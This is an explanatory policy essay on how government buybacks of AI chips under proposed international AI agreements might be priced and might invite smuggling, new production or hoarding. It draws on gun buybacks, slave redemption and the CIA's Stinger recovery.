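# Buyback prices for AI chips and the incentive to smuggle, make or hoard chips for redemption

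## What a chip buyback is and how it could attract chips

An AI chip buyback is a program in which a government or an international body pays the owners of AI chips to surrender them. The program then destroys the chips or keeps them where inspectors can check what they compute. The idea comes from proposals for international agreements to halt or limit the development of the most capable AI systems. These proposals rely largely on controlling the hardware. Governments have made similar payments for guns, fishing boats and vermin, but such payments can increase the supply of what the government wants to remove, as in the familiar story of people in colonial Delhi breeding cobras for the bounty. How far that could happen with AI chips depends on who can obtain another chip, what it costs them, and whether the program can distinguish that chip from the ones it was meant to collect.

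### What the chips are and why agreements would control them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100 and its newer B300 are examples. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. Because chips differ in computing power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single H100.

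Ordinary phones and laptops are a poor substitute for AI chips. The essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the largest successful training run on scattered hardware was about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips. It also cites an estimate that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

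Regulators focus on chips because the other ingredients of AI are easy to copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) says that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model, and the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte. Once a dangerous model exists, no government can easily prove to another that it has deleted every copy. Stopping the training is much easier because it requires a large number of chips, which come from very few factories. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines.

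Scher and colleagues, including Barnett, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (elementary arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The draft's figures imply that one H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, so a cluster of *n* chips would take roughly 11,700/*n* days to reach the banned level. That is two years for sixteen chips and less than twelve days for a thousand.

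Small holdings matter because of that division. A single H100 in a university office is harmless by the draft's standard and would never be registered under it. But somebody could collect a thousand H100s from owners who each held too few for anyone to notice, and a thousand in one warehouse would be a serious violation.

### Why pay, when a government could give an order

Governments would not need to buy most chips. Under the MIRI draft, private owners keep their chips and can still use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can stay where they are once they have inspectors and tamper-proof equipment. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move into a manageable number of secure sites. A government can order a large cloud company to comply without paying it, because the company cannot hide a building with its own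 electrical substation.

An order to surrender chips is less effective for smaller holdings. Someone with forty H100s in a rented unit could lose hardware that sold for more than a million dollars by complying without compensation, while staying silent carries some chance, perhaps a small one, of a visit from the authorities. If the chips were smuggled, the owner has even more reason to stay silent. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may lack the formal records that let investigators follow a purchase through banks and supply chains, and coming forward means admitting to the purchase. A payment, perhaps with some protection from prosecution, gives such an owner a reason to come forward. In the United States, the Constitution also requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use.

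There is still a reasonable case for relying on orders. An order needs no budget for purchases and gives nobody a reason to acquire a chip. Buying the entire world stock at the 2025 price of an H100 would cost roughly $630 billion (a crude figure, since the stock mixes many kinds of chip). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves the choice open. It lists, as a research question, which "carrots and sticks" could bring chips into central facilities, with options ranging from tax breaks and lighter regulation to sanctions and compulsion under the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense.

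### What the proposals contain

Appendix D.3 of the MIRI draft, on storage and compensation programs, contains the fullest discussion of payment in these proposals, though it is short. Governments could buy chips outright and place them in monitored facilities, or owners could keep control of their chips but house them there in return for benefits such as subsidized electricity. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere.

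Scher and colleagues rate each of their methods by the size of the clusters it would help find or bring in. The table shows their rating of compensation alongside their timetable for registering clusters and how long each cluster would need to reach the banned level of training.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Registration deadline | Days of computing to reach 10^24 FLOP | Usefulness of compensation within a country |
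|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 0.1 | no rating |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 | no rating |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 | somewhat useful |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 | very useful |
| 16 | Year 2 | 731 | very useful |
| 1 | never | 11,691 | no rating |

For verification between countries, they rate compensation as only somewhat useful at every cluster size from 16 chips upward. Within a country, they rate it highly for the same small clusters where sting operations and black-market monitoring score well, and where sales records and physical inspections start to become less effective. This places compensation among the tools for reaching chips that the authorities cannot easily see. The appendix adds that such programs could account for a large fraction of the domestic effort. That is more plausible as a share of owners than as a share of chips, since most of the world's AI computing power is in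 relatively few large facilities.

The passage sets no price, does not specify how much less a broken chip should fetch than a working one, and does not discuss how manufacturers, traders or foreign owners might respond to the offer. Other parts of the draft would limit those responses, above all the tracking of new chips from the factory and the export controls. But while the timetable puts large clusters under monitoring within days, before anyone could do much to profit from a payment, it gives the clusters for which compensation seems most useful between a hundred days and two years. That is ample time to order chips, ship them or collect them from other owners.

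The other prominent plan is *AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled *Plan A* that AI Futures Project published as a recommendation in July 2026. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarizes it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart it in 2040. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan requires chip factories, buyers and data centers to register with the government and submit to inspection, and buyers need further permission to resell chips. Eventually the chips carry cryptographic software that lets either country stop them.

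None of the rules in that account pays chip owners. The closest thing to an inducement is for states, since middle powers receive a share of computing power as a condition of joining. The lack of payment fits a plan that lets registered owners keep using their hardware, because they lose little beyond time spent on paperwork. The plan does less for owners who never register. A reply defending the plan in *introduction for and reactions to plan a* estimates that, even if chips were competently diverted before the deal began, a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had beforehand. The plan's defenders therefore expect some diversion and think the agreement could work despite it.

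The wider literature also gives payment little attention. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including the MIRI draft, into about thirty categories, from satellite surveillance to whistleblower protection, but paying owners is not one of them. Yet its main finding is probably the best argument for payment in the literature. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the computing power needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips fails before the other parts of enforcement do. Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. An offer of money might still work where search fails.

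### How many chips there are, and how many have no known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten take their count of frontier AI chips from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware. Epoch counts 20.2 million worldwide and has traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unidentified owners.

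The 4.5 million figure overstates the hidden stock, meaning existing chips that authorities have not located or traced to an owner. Many of these chips surely sit in ordinary company server rooms, and a government with sales records and tax filings would find owners that outside researchers cannot. Koopmanschap and Barten say only that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Some of those were smuggled, since the MIRI draft estimates that 100,000 to 1 million H100s entered China that way.

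The 15.7 million figure can mislead in the other direction, because knowing who owns a chip is different from knowing where it is. Epoch built a separate catalog of large data centers from permits, company documents and satellite images, and the facilities in it house just 15% of the total. The catalog targeted only the biggest sites, so a determined government should be able to locate a larger share.

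Even one percent of the world stock is about 200,000 chips, twice Barnett's upper figure for training a leading model. These chips would be far less dangerous scattered among thousands of owners than in one place, and many may be older or weaker models. But a buyback that brought in 200,000 chips would achieve little if its payments also caused another 200,000 to appear.

### Three ways a payment can bring in the wrong chips

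Four quantities matter once a buyback program opens. The *redemption price* is what the program pays per chip, or per unit of computing power, surrendered. An owner's *reservation value* is the lowest payment for which they would surrender a chip rather than keep, use or sell it. The *replacement cost* is what someone must spend to get another chip of the same kind by making it, buying it or bringing it from abroad. *Net removal* is how much the program reduces the number of chips available for use, which may be much less than the number handed in.

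An owner has reason to surrender a chip when the redemption price is above the owner's reservation value. Anyone has reason to get a chip for the program when the redemption price is above the replacement cost, including the trouble of getting past the program's checks. A designer would like a price above the reservation value of the owners who matter but below everyone else's replacement cost. Such a price is hard to set in an open market, because an owner who can sell a chip for $20,000 will not surrender it for $15,000, and a buyer with $20,000 can get another one.

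**Production for redemption** is making a chip to collect the buyback payment. If a program pays $3,000 for an outdated model that a manufacturer can still make for $2,000, the manufacturer can earn $1,000 on each new chip it redeems. This would be hard to do in secret with the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that no covert factory could make them today, and they add that if every new chip goes into monitored facilities, the search for hidden chips has to be done only once, at the start of the agreement. Such tracking would also help a buyback, because new chips could not replace the hidden ones it bought. Without tracking, manufacturers may not need secrecy, because the program's own rules might accept new chips.

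**Cross-border movement** is a form of arbitrage in which a trader buys used chips cheaply in a country with no buyback program and redeems them for more in a country that has one. This response is harder to judge than the others because the chips were real and somebody could have used them. If the former owner of a chip doesn't replace it, the world has one fewer chip in use, but if the owner spends the proceeds on a newer one, the paying country has financed an upgrade abroad.

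**Stockpiling** means acquiring or keeping chips in expectation of the payment. For example, a company that hears about a program a year in advance might keep old servers it would otherwise have scrapped. The usual defense is a *cut-off date* by which a chip must have existed, or its owner must have held or registered it, to qualify. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might also stockpile chips, but to keep computing power that nobody monitors. Those chips will never be turned in for payment, though before the program opens, the government stockpiles look the same as the companies'.

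Some owners would wait for the restrictions to lift. Under most proposals to limit AI, the limits would eventually end, as Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. A stored chip therefore keeps some value, though how much is uncertain. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the annual fall in the price of a given amount of computing power at 30%. At that rate, a chip stored through a five-year pause, the length envisioned in Plan A, would keep about a sixth of its value. But a pause that also slowed chip production would slow that decline and give owners more reason to hold out.

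## Deciding what counts as success: chips handed in or chips taken out of use

The easiest way to report on a buyback is to count the chips handed in. The agency holds every surrendered chip and its serial number, so it can announce a total the same day. Net removal is much harder to establish because it depends on how many chips would have been available for use without the program, which nobody can observe. American cities have been buying guns from residents since 1974, and their experience shows that a count of surrenders may be a poor measure of net removal.

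### What the gun counts missed

Baltimore held the first of these buybacks. It paid $50 for any firearm, with no questions asked, and collected about 13,500 guns for around $660,000. Homicides and gun assaults then rose by more than half. Crime might have risen as much without the buyback, so the increase doesn't prove that the program failed. A fair test has to compare Baltimore with other cities.

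Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson (2021), in *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?*, ran such a test. They searched news archives and city records and found 339 buybacks held between 1991 and 2015. The median program collected 157 guns, about 4 for every 10,000 county residents. They then used monthly reports from 245 police agencies, each serving at least 50,000 people, to compare the change in gun crime after a buyback with the change over the same period in places without one. Their estimate of the effect used 94 buybacks in 43 cities.

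Gun crime did not fall, and the estimate rules out, with 95% confidence, a drop of more than 1.1% in the year after a buyback. Gun crime rose by about 7% in the first two months, though under a stricter statistical test that increase could be due to chance. National death records showed no fall in gun suicides or homicides. Ferrazares and colleagues suggest that cities pay too little to attract many guns, that most sellers are unlikely to commit crimes, and that the guns are older and in worse condition than average. In a 1992 Seattle buyback, the average participant was 51 and 17% of the guns did not work.

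The main reply is that the programs were too small to test the idea. *Gun Buyback Programs in the United States* (Charbonneau, 2023), a review for the research organization RAND, calls the evidence "limited and mixed at best" but adds that effects could go undetected because owners turn in a tiny fraction of a community's guns. Americans own about 1.2 guns per person, so the median buyback's 4 guns per 10,000 people is roughly 0.03% of the stock. If gun crime fell in exact proportion to the number of guns, a 1.1% drop would require a buyback more than thirty times larger. The study is therefore good evidence that these programs did little about crime, but only weak evidence about what a large program would do.

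After a mass shooting in 1996, Australia ran a buyback that collected more than 640,000 guns, about 20% of those in private hands. The government also banned several types of gun and tightened the rules for buying others, so the effect of the payments is hard to isolate. According to Ferrazares and colleagues, one study linked surrendering more guns to a steep fall in gun suicides, and a later study found a similar pattern in deaths that did not involve guns.

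A small chip buyback could achieve something that a small gun buyback could not, provided it bought the right chips. The same 0.03% of the world's AI chips would be about 6,700, and if those were H100s in one building, they could reach the MIRI draft's banned level of training in less than two days. The buyback's managers would have no equivalent of crime statistics to check their results against, because the best result would be a training run that never happens. They would have to estimate the change in the stock of chips directly.

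### What each surrendered chip contributes

Suppose a program in one country collects 10,000 chips. How much each chip reduces the number in use depends on what would have happened to it without the program and on whether its owner replaces it. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

| Kind of chip | Handed in | Assumption | Net removal in the country | Net removal in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
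| In use | 2,000 | Owners replace half with extra new chips | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hidden stock that might have been used | 1,500 | Owners replace none | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Idle or broken | 2,500 | One in five would have run again | 500 | 500 |
| Brought from abroad for the payment | 2,000 | Half would have run abroad; owners replace none | 0 | 1,000 |
| Newly made for the payment | 2,000 | Factories made them in addition to normal output | 0 | 0 |
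| Total | 10,000 | | 3,000 | 4,000 |

The program would announce that it had collected 10,000 chips, but the country would have only 3,000 fewer available for use, and the world 4,000 fewer. An international agreement should be judged mostly by the world figure, though a government spending its own taxpayers' money may look first at the national one. Either total should be given in H100-equivalents as well as chips, because otherwise a program could make its results look better by collecting large numbers of old, slow models.

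The first two rows also differ in whether inspectors are likely to be checking the chip already, which the table does not show. Under an agreement that lets registered owners keep running their hardware, inspectors already check many of the chips in use. Moving one of those into storage reduces the number available without making a secret training run much harder. A working chip in an unregistered storeroom may be idle now but could later become part of a hidden cluster. For this kind of agreement, the more useful measure is the net number of unmonitored chips removed.

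Scher and colleagues would treat broken chips as working chips until inspectors certify their destruction, and would forbid the salvage or resale of their parts without permission. That rule is sensible for inspections, but it would overstate a buyback's success, because 2,500 dead chips handed in would count as 2,500 taken out of use. The agency could instead test a random sample on arrival and estimate how many a competent repair shop could have fixed.

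The zero for newly made chips also assumes that factories produced 2,000 extra chips for the program. If they were already running at full capacity, those 2,000 chips would otherwise have gone to other customers, and the program has removed all of them. Surrendering a hidden chip, by contrast, removes nothing if the owner uses the money to buy an extra one from the factory. Working out how many chips the program removed therefore requires knowing both where they came from and how producers and other buyers respond to its purchases.

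### How much of a purchase the market replaces

Economists describe these responses with two numbers. The elasticity of supply, *e*, is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, *d*, is the percentage by which other buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. (Demand elasticities are normally negative; *d* here is the size without the minus sign.)

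Take a market in which *Q* chips a year reach buyers, and let a program buy *B* more. The program might buy new chips, or it might take old ones from owners who then go looking for replacements. In both cases the market has to find *B* extra chips, and the competition for them pushes up the price. If the price rises by a fraction *x*, producers supply *e* × *x* × *Q* more chips and other users buy *d* × *x* × *Q* fewer. Together these must cover the program's purchase:

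*e* × *x* × *Q* + *d* × *x* × *Q* = *B*

The price therefore rises by *x* = *B* / (*Q* × (*e* + *d*)). Putting that back into the two responses gives:

Extra output = *B* × *e* / (*e* + *d*)

Fall in other users' holdings = *B* × *d* / (*e* + *d*)

The second quantity is net removal. Suppose a million chips a year reach buyers, the program buys 100,000, *e* is 2 and *d* is 0.5. The price rises by 4%, producers make 80,000 more chips, and other users end up with 20,000 fewer, so net removal is 20% of what the program bought. At about $20,000 a chip, the government pays about $100,000 for each chip removed on net.

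Now suppose producers cannot respond at all, so *e* is 0. The price rises by 20%, enough to make other users give up 100,000 chips, so each chip the program buys means one fewer in use.

A buyback removes few chips on net when AI companies will pay almost any price for them, even if supply is already tight. The companies give up few chips when the price rises, and producers fill most of the gap. With *e* at 2 and *d* at 0.1, net removal falls below 5%.

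The formula is an approximation that works best for modest purchases, and it treats all chips as interchangeable. It also uses a single supply elasticity, although the response of supply to price changes over time. A factory that cannot raise output this month may be able to in three years, so a program that starts well can become steadily less effective unless the agreement controls new production.

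*Some Simple Analytics of Slave Redemption* (Karlan and Krueger, 2007) applies the same supply-and-demand analysis to charities that bought the freedom of enslaved people in Sudan. Critics feared that the money would encourage slave raiders to capture more people. In the model, the charities' purchases raise the price, so slaveholders keep fewer people but raiders capture more. As a result, some people suffer a period of slavery that they would otherwise have avoided.

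The philosopher Bunzl writes in *Fusion* that buying the freedom of ten people leads to the enslavement of at most ten others, and probably fewer. Bunzl had feared that each purchase might cause more than one new enslavement, but that cannot happen in this model because *e* / (*e* + *d*) is never greater than 1. For chips, this means that if a buyback changes only the price, the worst it can do is waste its money.

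A program can reduce slavery without raising the price of slaves, although the earlier model seems to rule this out. *Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves* (Rogers and Swinnerton, 2004) shows how, using a model in which sellers need time to find a buyer. When charities enter the market, sellers wait less, and trading becomes more profitable even at the old price. Raiders capture more people, but not enough to match the number freed, partly because each further capture costs more. The number of people entering long-term slavery therefore falls although the price has not moved. Some people had defended the purchases in Sudan by pointing out that the price had stayed at about $50. That doesn't prove their case, because in this model a steady price is consistent with both the extra captures and the fall in long-term slavery.

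Rogers and Swinnerton's model also implies that a buyback at the market price will not draw chips out of hidden clusters. Suppose a smuggled chip is worth $25,000 to the company running it, but traders sell such chips for $20,000 because buyers can bargain. A program that offers $20,000 will buy from traders but never from the company, so it can only slow the growth of hidden clusters. The model assumes that every user gets the same value from a chip, which is too simple, since some owners surely have chips they barely use. The problem remains for owners who use their chips intensively, and they may be the ones an agreement most needs to reach.

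### Whether to want smuggled chips

The designers of an agreement have reason to want smuggled chips more than any others. Smuggled chips are hard to trace, and Scher and colleagues warn that smuggling networks could assemble them into unmonitored clusters. The serial numbers on chips handed in could also help investigators find the distributors they went missing from. On this view, a large intake of smuggled chips suggests that the program is reaching the right people.

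One objection to buying back smuggled chips is that the payment may finance the next shipment. An economist made a similar argument in the blog post *Should you buy freedom for slaves?*, after the newspaper columnist Nicholas Kristof bought the freedom of two girls held in a Cambodian brothel. The owner presumably kept as many captives as was profitable and would replace any who left. If Kristof had overpaid, owners might expect high prices in future, and the cash could fund more purchases. Similarly, someone who sells a thousand smuggled chips to a government for $20 million has the money and contacts to bring in another thousand, or perhaps more.

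The formula leaves out these effects because it doesn't account for a seller's cash or expectations. They could in principle make net removal negative. The economist did not say that they would, because each additional victim is harder to trick or capture than the last. Smuggling should also become harder as an agreement tightens export controls, which would probably reduce restocking without ending it.

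One large harm in buying slaves' freedom has no counterpart in chip buybacks. Rogers and Swinnerton urge extreme caution about buying slaves' freedom in Sudan because the raids were so violent that even a person freed soon afterwards had suffered terribly. A chip that crosses a border and reaches the program a few days later harms nobody by making the trip. The remaining drawbacks are the money paid to smugglers and the time the chips spend in their hands.

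In the same model, a seller with a one-in-twelve chance of finding a buyer each month waits a year on average. By the MIRI draft's figures, a trader who holds a thousand H100s for two weeks has enough computing time for a banned training run, if someone can connect and power the chips. While waiting, the trader could also sell to a secret project that makes a better offer. A program with long queues and few appointments might therefore leave a growing stock of smuggled chips available to the people it is trying to stop.

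Much of the disagreement arises because people have different sellers in mind. A small company that bought forty smuggled chips two years ago and no longer has a supplier removes almost forty chips from the unmonitored stock by surrendering them. A trader with a working supply route may remove none, because it can replace them. Where the trader's chips came from also matters. If they came from a registered data center abroad, inspectors were already monitoring them, and buying them back only undoes the smuggling that the payment caused. If they came from an unmonitored warehouse abroad, the buyback shrinks the world's unmonitored stock, though not the receiving country's.

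Officials running a buyback should therefore welcome chips that were smuggled before anyone expected a payment, and worry about chips smuggled afterwards. The same money also achieves more once border controls and the tracking of new chips have closed most supply routes, because the chips it buys are then much harder to replace. While those routes are open, smugglers may be able to replace the chips within weeks.

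## Setting the redemption price

The redemption price needs to be high enough that owners hand in their chips, but low enough that traders can't profit by smuggling, making or hoarding chips to redeem. Whether such a price exists depends on how much a chip earns, how much it costs to replace and the penalty for keeping one illegally.

### When a price can work

Call the redemption price *P* and the owner's reservation value, which it has to exceed, *V*. A trader who wants to profit from the program must spend *C* on a chip and *T* on transport. There is also a probability *q* that officials catch the trader, who then loses the chip and pays a fine *F*. The trader's expected profit is:

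(1 − *q*) × *P* − *q* × *F* − *C* − *T*

This is positive only if *P* is above (*C* + *T* + *q* × *F*) / (1 − *q*). A price that attracts the owner but not the trader must therefore satisfy:

*V* < *P* < (*C* + *T* + *q* × *F*) / (1 − *q*)

This range is the price window. For example, Hashrate Index's *Announcement* of a price index for AI servers gives a median asking price of $246,000 for a refurbished server with eight H100s, or $30,750 a chip. If transport costs $1,000 a chip and nobody checks where chips come from, the ceiling is $31,750. If officials catch one trader in five and fine each one caught $20,000 a chip, the ceiling rises to about $44,700.

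The window is empty when *V* is above the ceiling. For an owner who can sell an H100 on the open market for $30,000, it is only $1,750 wide without checks. It is much wider for an owner with no good buyer, such as someone with smuggled H100s in a storeroom, who might accept $10,000 each.

The ceiling is much lower for some sellers than market prices suggest. For a manufacturer, *C* is the cost of making a chip, which is well below what customers pay. Regional price differences can also eliminate the window. A B300 server costs up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's grey market, but its median asking price in Hashrate Index's data is $544,280.

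How a program defines a chip also affects whether people can profit from redemption. Hashrate Index found a new circuit board carrying eight H100s, without the rest of the server, on sale for $179,000. If a program paid the refurbished server price for any eight H100s, anyone who bought that board and turned it in would make $67,000.

### What a chip earns

An owner who rents out chips can estimate *V* from the income they would give up. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the startup Liquid Compute put the rent for a B300 at $7.19 an hour on November 24, 2026. At that rate, an eight-chip server in constant use would gross about $504,000 a year and cover the median asking price in thirteen months.

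Running costs and falling rents reduce the chip's value. Suppose customers rent it 80% of the time, running it costs $10,000 a year (an invented figure), and rents fall by 30% a year. The chip earns about $40,000 after costs in its first year and $2,000 in its fifth, after which the owner would switch it off. Discounted at 10% a year, this income is worth about $75,000 today. Sellers ask a similar price for new B300 servers, $68,000 per chip, as one would expect if buyers make similar calculations.

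The estimate is sensitive to the rent, and published rents differ. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied B300 rent of $10.85 on November 28, about 50% higher than Liquid Compute's figure. At that rate, the same calculation gives $134,000. A program with legal powers should look at actual contracts instead of choosing between indexes.

Rents do not fall steadily, either. The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from the research firm SemiAnalysis shows the firm's H100 index dropping from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then barely moving through March 2026. Liquid Compute's B300 rent rose from $4.55 to $7.72 in the year to October 2026. If B300 rents held at $7.19 for five years, the chip in the example would be worth about $153,000.

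Few owners could insist on that much, because they could take the money and buy another chip. A new B300 takes 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, so an owner who replaces one pays about $68,000 and loses $20,000 to $31,000 of income while waiting. An offer of $100,000 would persuade almost any owner who can order a replacement to sell, but it would also give them the money to buy it.

Long rental contracts usually pay less per hour than short ones. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, found that five-year contracts pay between a quarter and just under half of the short-term rate. If those proportions hold for a B300, with a short-term rate of $7.19 an hour, a chip rented continuously on a five-year contract is worth roughly $20,000 to $74,000 to its owner. The owner may also owe the customer damages for ending the contract early.

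Debt can stop an owner from selling. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the loan agreements of three large computing companies, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, forbid them to sell their AI servers in the ordinary course of business. Those companies are easy to find and would probably keep their chips under monitoring. A smaller borrower with similar terms would need the lender's consent to surrender any chips, and the lender would probably want at least the unpaid balance of the loan.

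### How a ban lowers the price

A ban on unmonitored use reduces what a hidden chip is worth. Suppose someone hides the B300 valued at $75,000 above, and the authorities confiscate any hidden chip they find and fine the owner $50,000. The owner earns nothing from the chip in the year it is found. If it is still hidden, the owner gives it up once the expected fine exceeds the expected income.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Value of keeping the chip hidden |
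|---|---|
| 0% | $75,000 |
| 10% | $47,000 |
| 20% | $28,000 |
| 30% | $14,000 |
| 40% | $4,000 |

At 50% the owner would be better off surrendering the chip for nothing. These values assume that hidden chips earn as much as legal ones and that surrendering is safe. An owner who expects to be arrested for turning in a chip will want a higher price or won't turn it in, so protection from prosecution can save the program money.

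The chance of discovery has to be real. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would raise it by protecting people who report concealed chips and requiring countries to offer them asylum, and it suggests that states could pay them. If ten people know about a hidden cluster and each has a 3% chance of reporting it in a given year, the yearly risk of discovery is about 26%. The draft's international inspections would add little to the risk for small owners, because each inspection needs the unanimous approval of an executive council and each country would face at most twenty a year. Local police and tax inspectors would have to do most of the searching.

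A restriction on supply differs from a ban on use because it can make existing chips more valuable. US export controls limit what China can buy, but a Chinese company that gets a chip can run it as it likes. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that five-year-old servers with Nvidia's A100 chip tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000, after a crackdown on smuggling.

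Both effects may have appeared in November 2026, when a US rule restricted the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centers in five countries. Stan reports that Asian data centers built for those companies began looking for American customers, and B300 rents on Liquid Compute's index fell 7% in a month. The rule took effect only five days before the last reading, so it may explain only part of the fall. Inside China, B300 rents rose nearly 10% from mid-November, according to the Taiwanese news report *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026).

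An international limit could split the market in the same way. Most owners would find a hidden chip harder to use, but a secret project might pay more for it because there would be no legal suppliers left. If a government backed the project, fines would not deter it, and it would be hard to outbid through a buyback.

Even so, the ban should take effect before the program fixes its price. Suppose a government offers $75,000 a chip and then introduces a ban that makes owners willing to accept $28,000. The government would overpay by as much as $470 million on 10,000 chips. If the ban also drove the legal market price below $75,000, traders could buy chips on the market and redeem them at a profit.

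A long gap between the ban and the buyback offer would also give owners time to sell their chips elsewhere, in some cases to the people the ban is meant to stop. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written about two weeks after the US rule, says that data-center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Owners facing a global ban would look for buyers just as quickly. The government should probably announce the ban and the buyback on the same day, enforce the ban at once, and set a price that reflects what chips are worth under the ban.

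### The CIA's attempt to buy back Stingers

The United States has tried to buy back Stinger missiles, which are small, valuable and dangerous, from owners it could not find. In 1986 and 1987 the CIA sent about 1,000 of these shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles to Afghan fighters resisting the Soviet army, according to Slate. Hundreds were still missing when the war ended, and the agency tried to buy them before terrorists or hostile governments did.

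The Roanoke Times' *Blunders Alleged in Plan to Recover U.S. Stingers* (1994) reported that Congress had authorized more than $65 million over three years. Slate puts that at about twice the cost of the original 1,000 missiles, which implies they cost around $32,500 each. BICC's *FIM-92 Stinger*, a fact sheet from a German research institute, describes a smaller program, with a budget of $55 million for around 300 missiles, or about $183,000 each.

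The CIA's early offers for Stinger missiles seem to have been too low. *As Afghan War Funding Dries Up, Weapons Flood Pakistani Market*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes arms dealers near the Afghan border as saying that Stingers had sold for about $80,000 since the mid-1980s. The CIA paid $65,000 in the early 1990s, including the middleman's commission, according to Dawn's *26 stingers retrieved 200 still missing*. If both figures are right, an owner with access to the market had no financial reason to sell to the CIA. The Sioux City Journal reported that the CIA was apparently being outbid, and listed agents of Iran, the Medellín drug cartel and the Irish Republican Army among those who had tried to get the missiles.

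The agency eventually offered at least $100,000 and perhaps $200,000 per missile, or three to six times the original cost. Slate says the most immediate effect was a higher black-market price. That is plausible, since the agency had $65 million to spend in a market of a few hundred missiles. But it is hard to prove, because other buyers were competing and the CIA had stopped supplying new missiles. None of these accounts gives a series of market prices that would separate the agency's effect from that of other buyers.

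A higher price would not by itself mean the program had failed. Afghan commanders could not make Stingers, so raising the price would have added almost none to the supply, and each missile the CIA bought was one that another buyer could not have. The sellers' use of the money is more worrying. Kuperman, who wrote a history of the Stinger transfers, told Slate that sellers could spend it on cheaper anti-aircraft missiles and other weapons. Early models of such missiles sold on the black market for several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Man-Portable Air Defense System (MANPADS) Proliferation*. If they cost $5,000 each, someone who sold a Stinger for $100,000 could buy twenty. Similarly, the owner of a B300 who received $75,000 could buy two refurbished H100s and recover much of the computing power.

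It is unclear how many Stingers the CIA recovered. BICC says the government collected most of those it had delivered, while a former intelligence officer quoted by Slate called the program an abysmal failure. They may be using different totals, since BICC puts the number supplied at nearly 500 but notes claims of up to 2,000. The United States resumed buying after the September 2001 attacks. Dawn reports that it retrieved 26 missiles, paying owners $120,000 each, and that more than 200 were still missing. An owner who had turned down $65,000 a decade earlier could now get nearly twice as much.

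Prices were far lower in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, when the occupation authority paid $500 each for missiles looted from government stockpiles. The comparison is loose because these were not Stingers, but it is consistent with the idea that owners accept low prices when supply is plentiful and they have few other buyers.

### Choosing a rule for the price

Officials need a pricing rule they can apply to thousands of chips without negotiating each one. The table applies six rules to a three-year-old H100, assuming for simplicity that its owner paid $40,555, Hashrate Index's median price for a chip in a new server.

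| Rule | Payment | Response it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost | $40,555 | Buying used chips for $30,750 and redeeming them; inflated invoices |
| Cost less depreciation over six years | $20,278 | Selling to someone else |
| Market price on a fixed past date | $30,750, if that was the price | Buying chips whenever the market falls below the fixed price |
| Payment per H100-equivalent | $30,750, if that is the rate | Choosing or designing chips that score well for their cost |
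| Reverse auction | Depends on the bids | Bringing in broken and outdated chips first |
| Price that falls over time | $30,750 at first, less each month | Waiting, if owners expect officials to raise it again |

Paying the original cost would reward whoever paid most. A Chinese company with smuggled chips could claim the black-market premium it paid, so the government would be refunding the smuggler's profit. Paying the depreciated cost avoids overpaying for old hardware, and lenders already use a version of this method. CoreWeave's lenders, for example, agreed to write its chips down to zero in equal steps over six years. However, such a schedule may not match market prices. It would value a five-year-old A100 server at a sixth of its original cost, but some servers of that age tripled in price in China.

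If the program bases its price on the market price before the announcement, its own purchases cannot push that price up. The choice of date matters a great deal, because a B300 price based on rents would have been about 70% higher in October 2026 than a year earlier. The program could limit the risk of overpaying by paying the fixed price or the current market price, whichever is lower.

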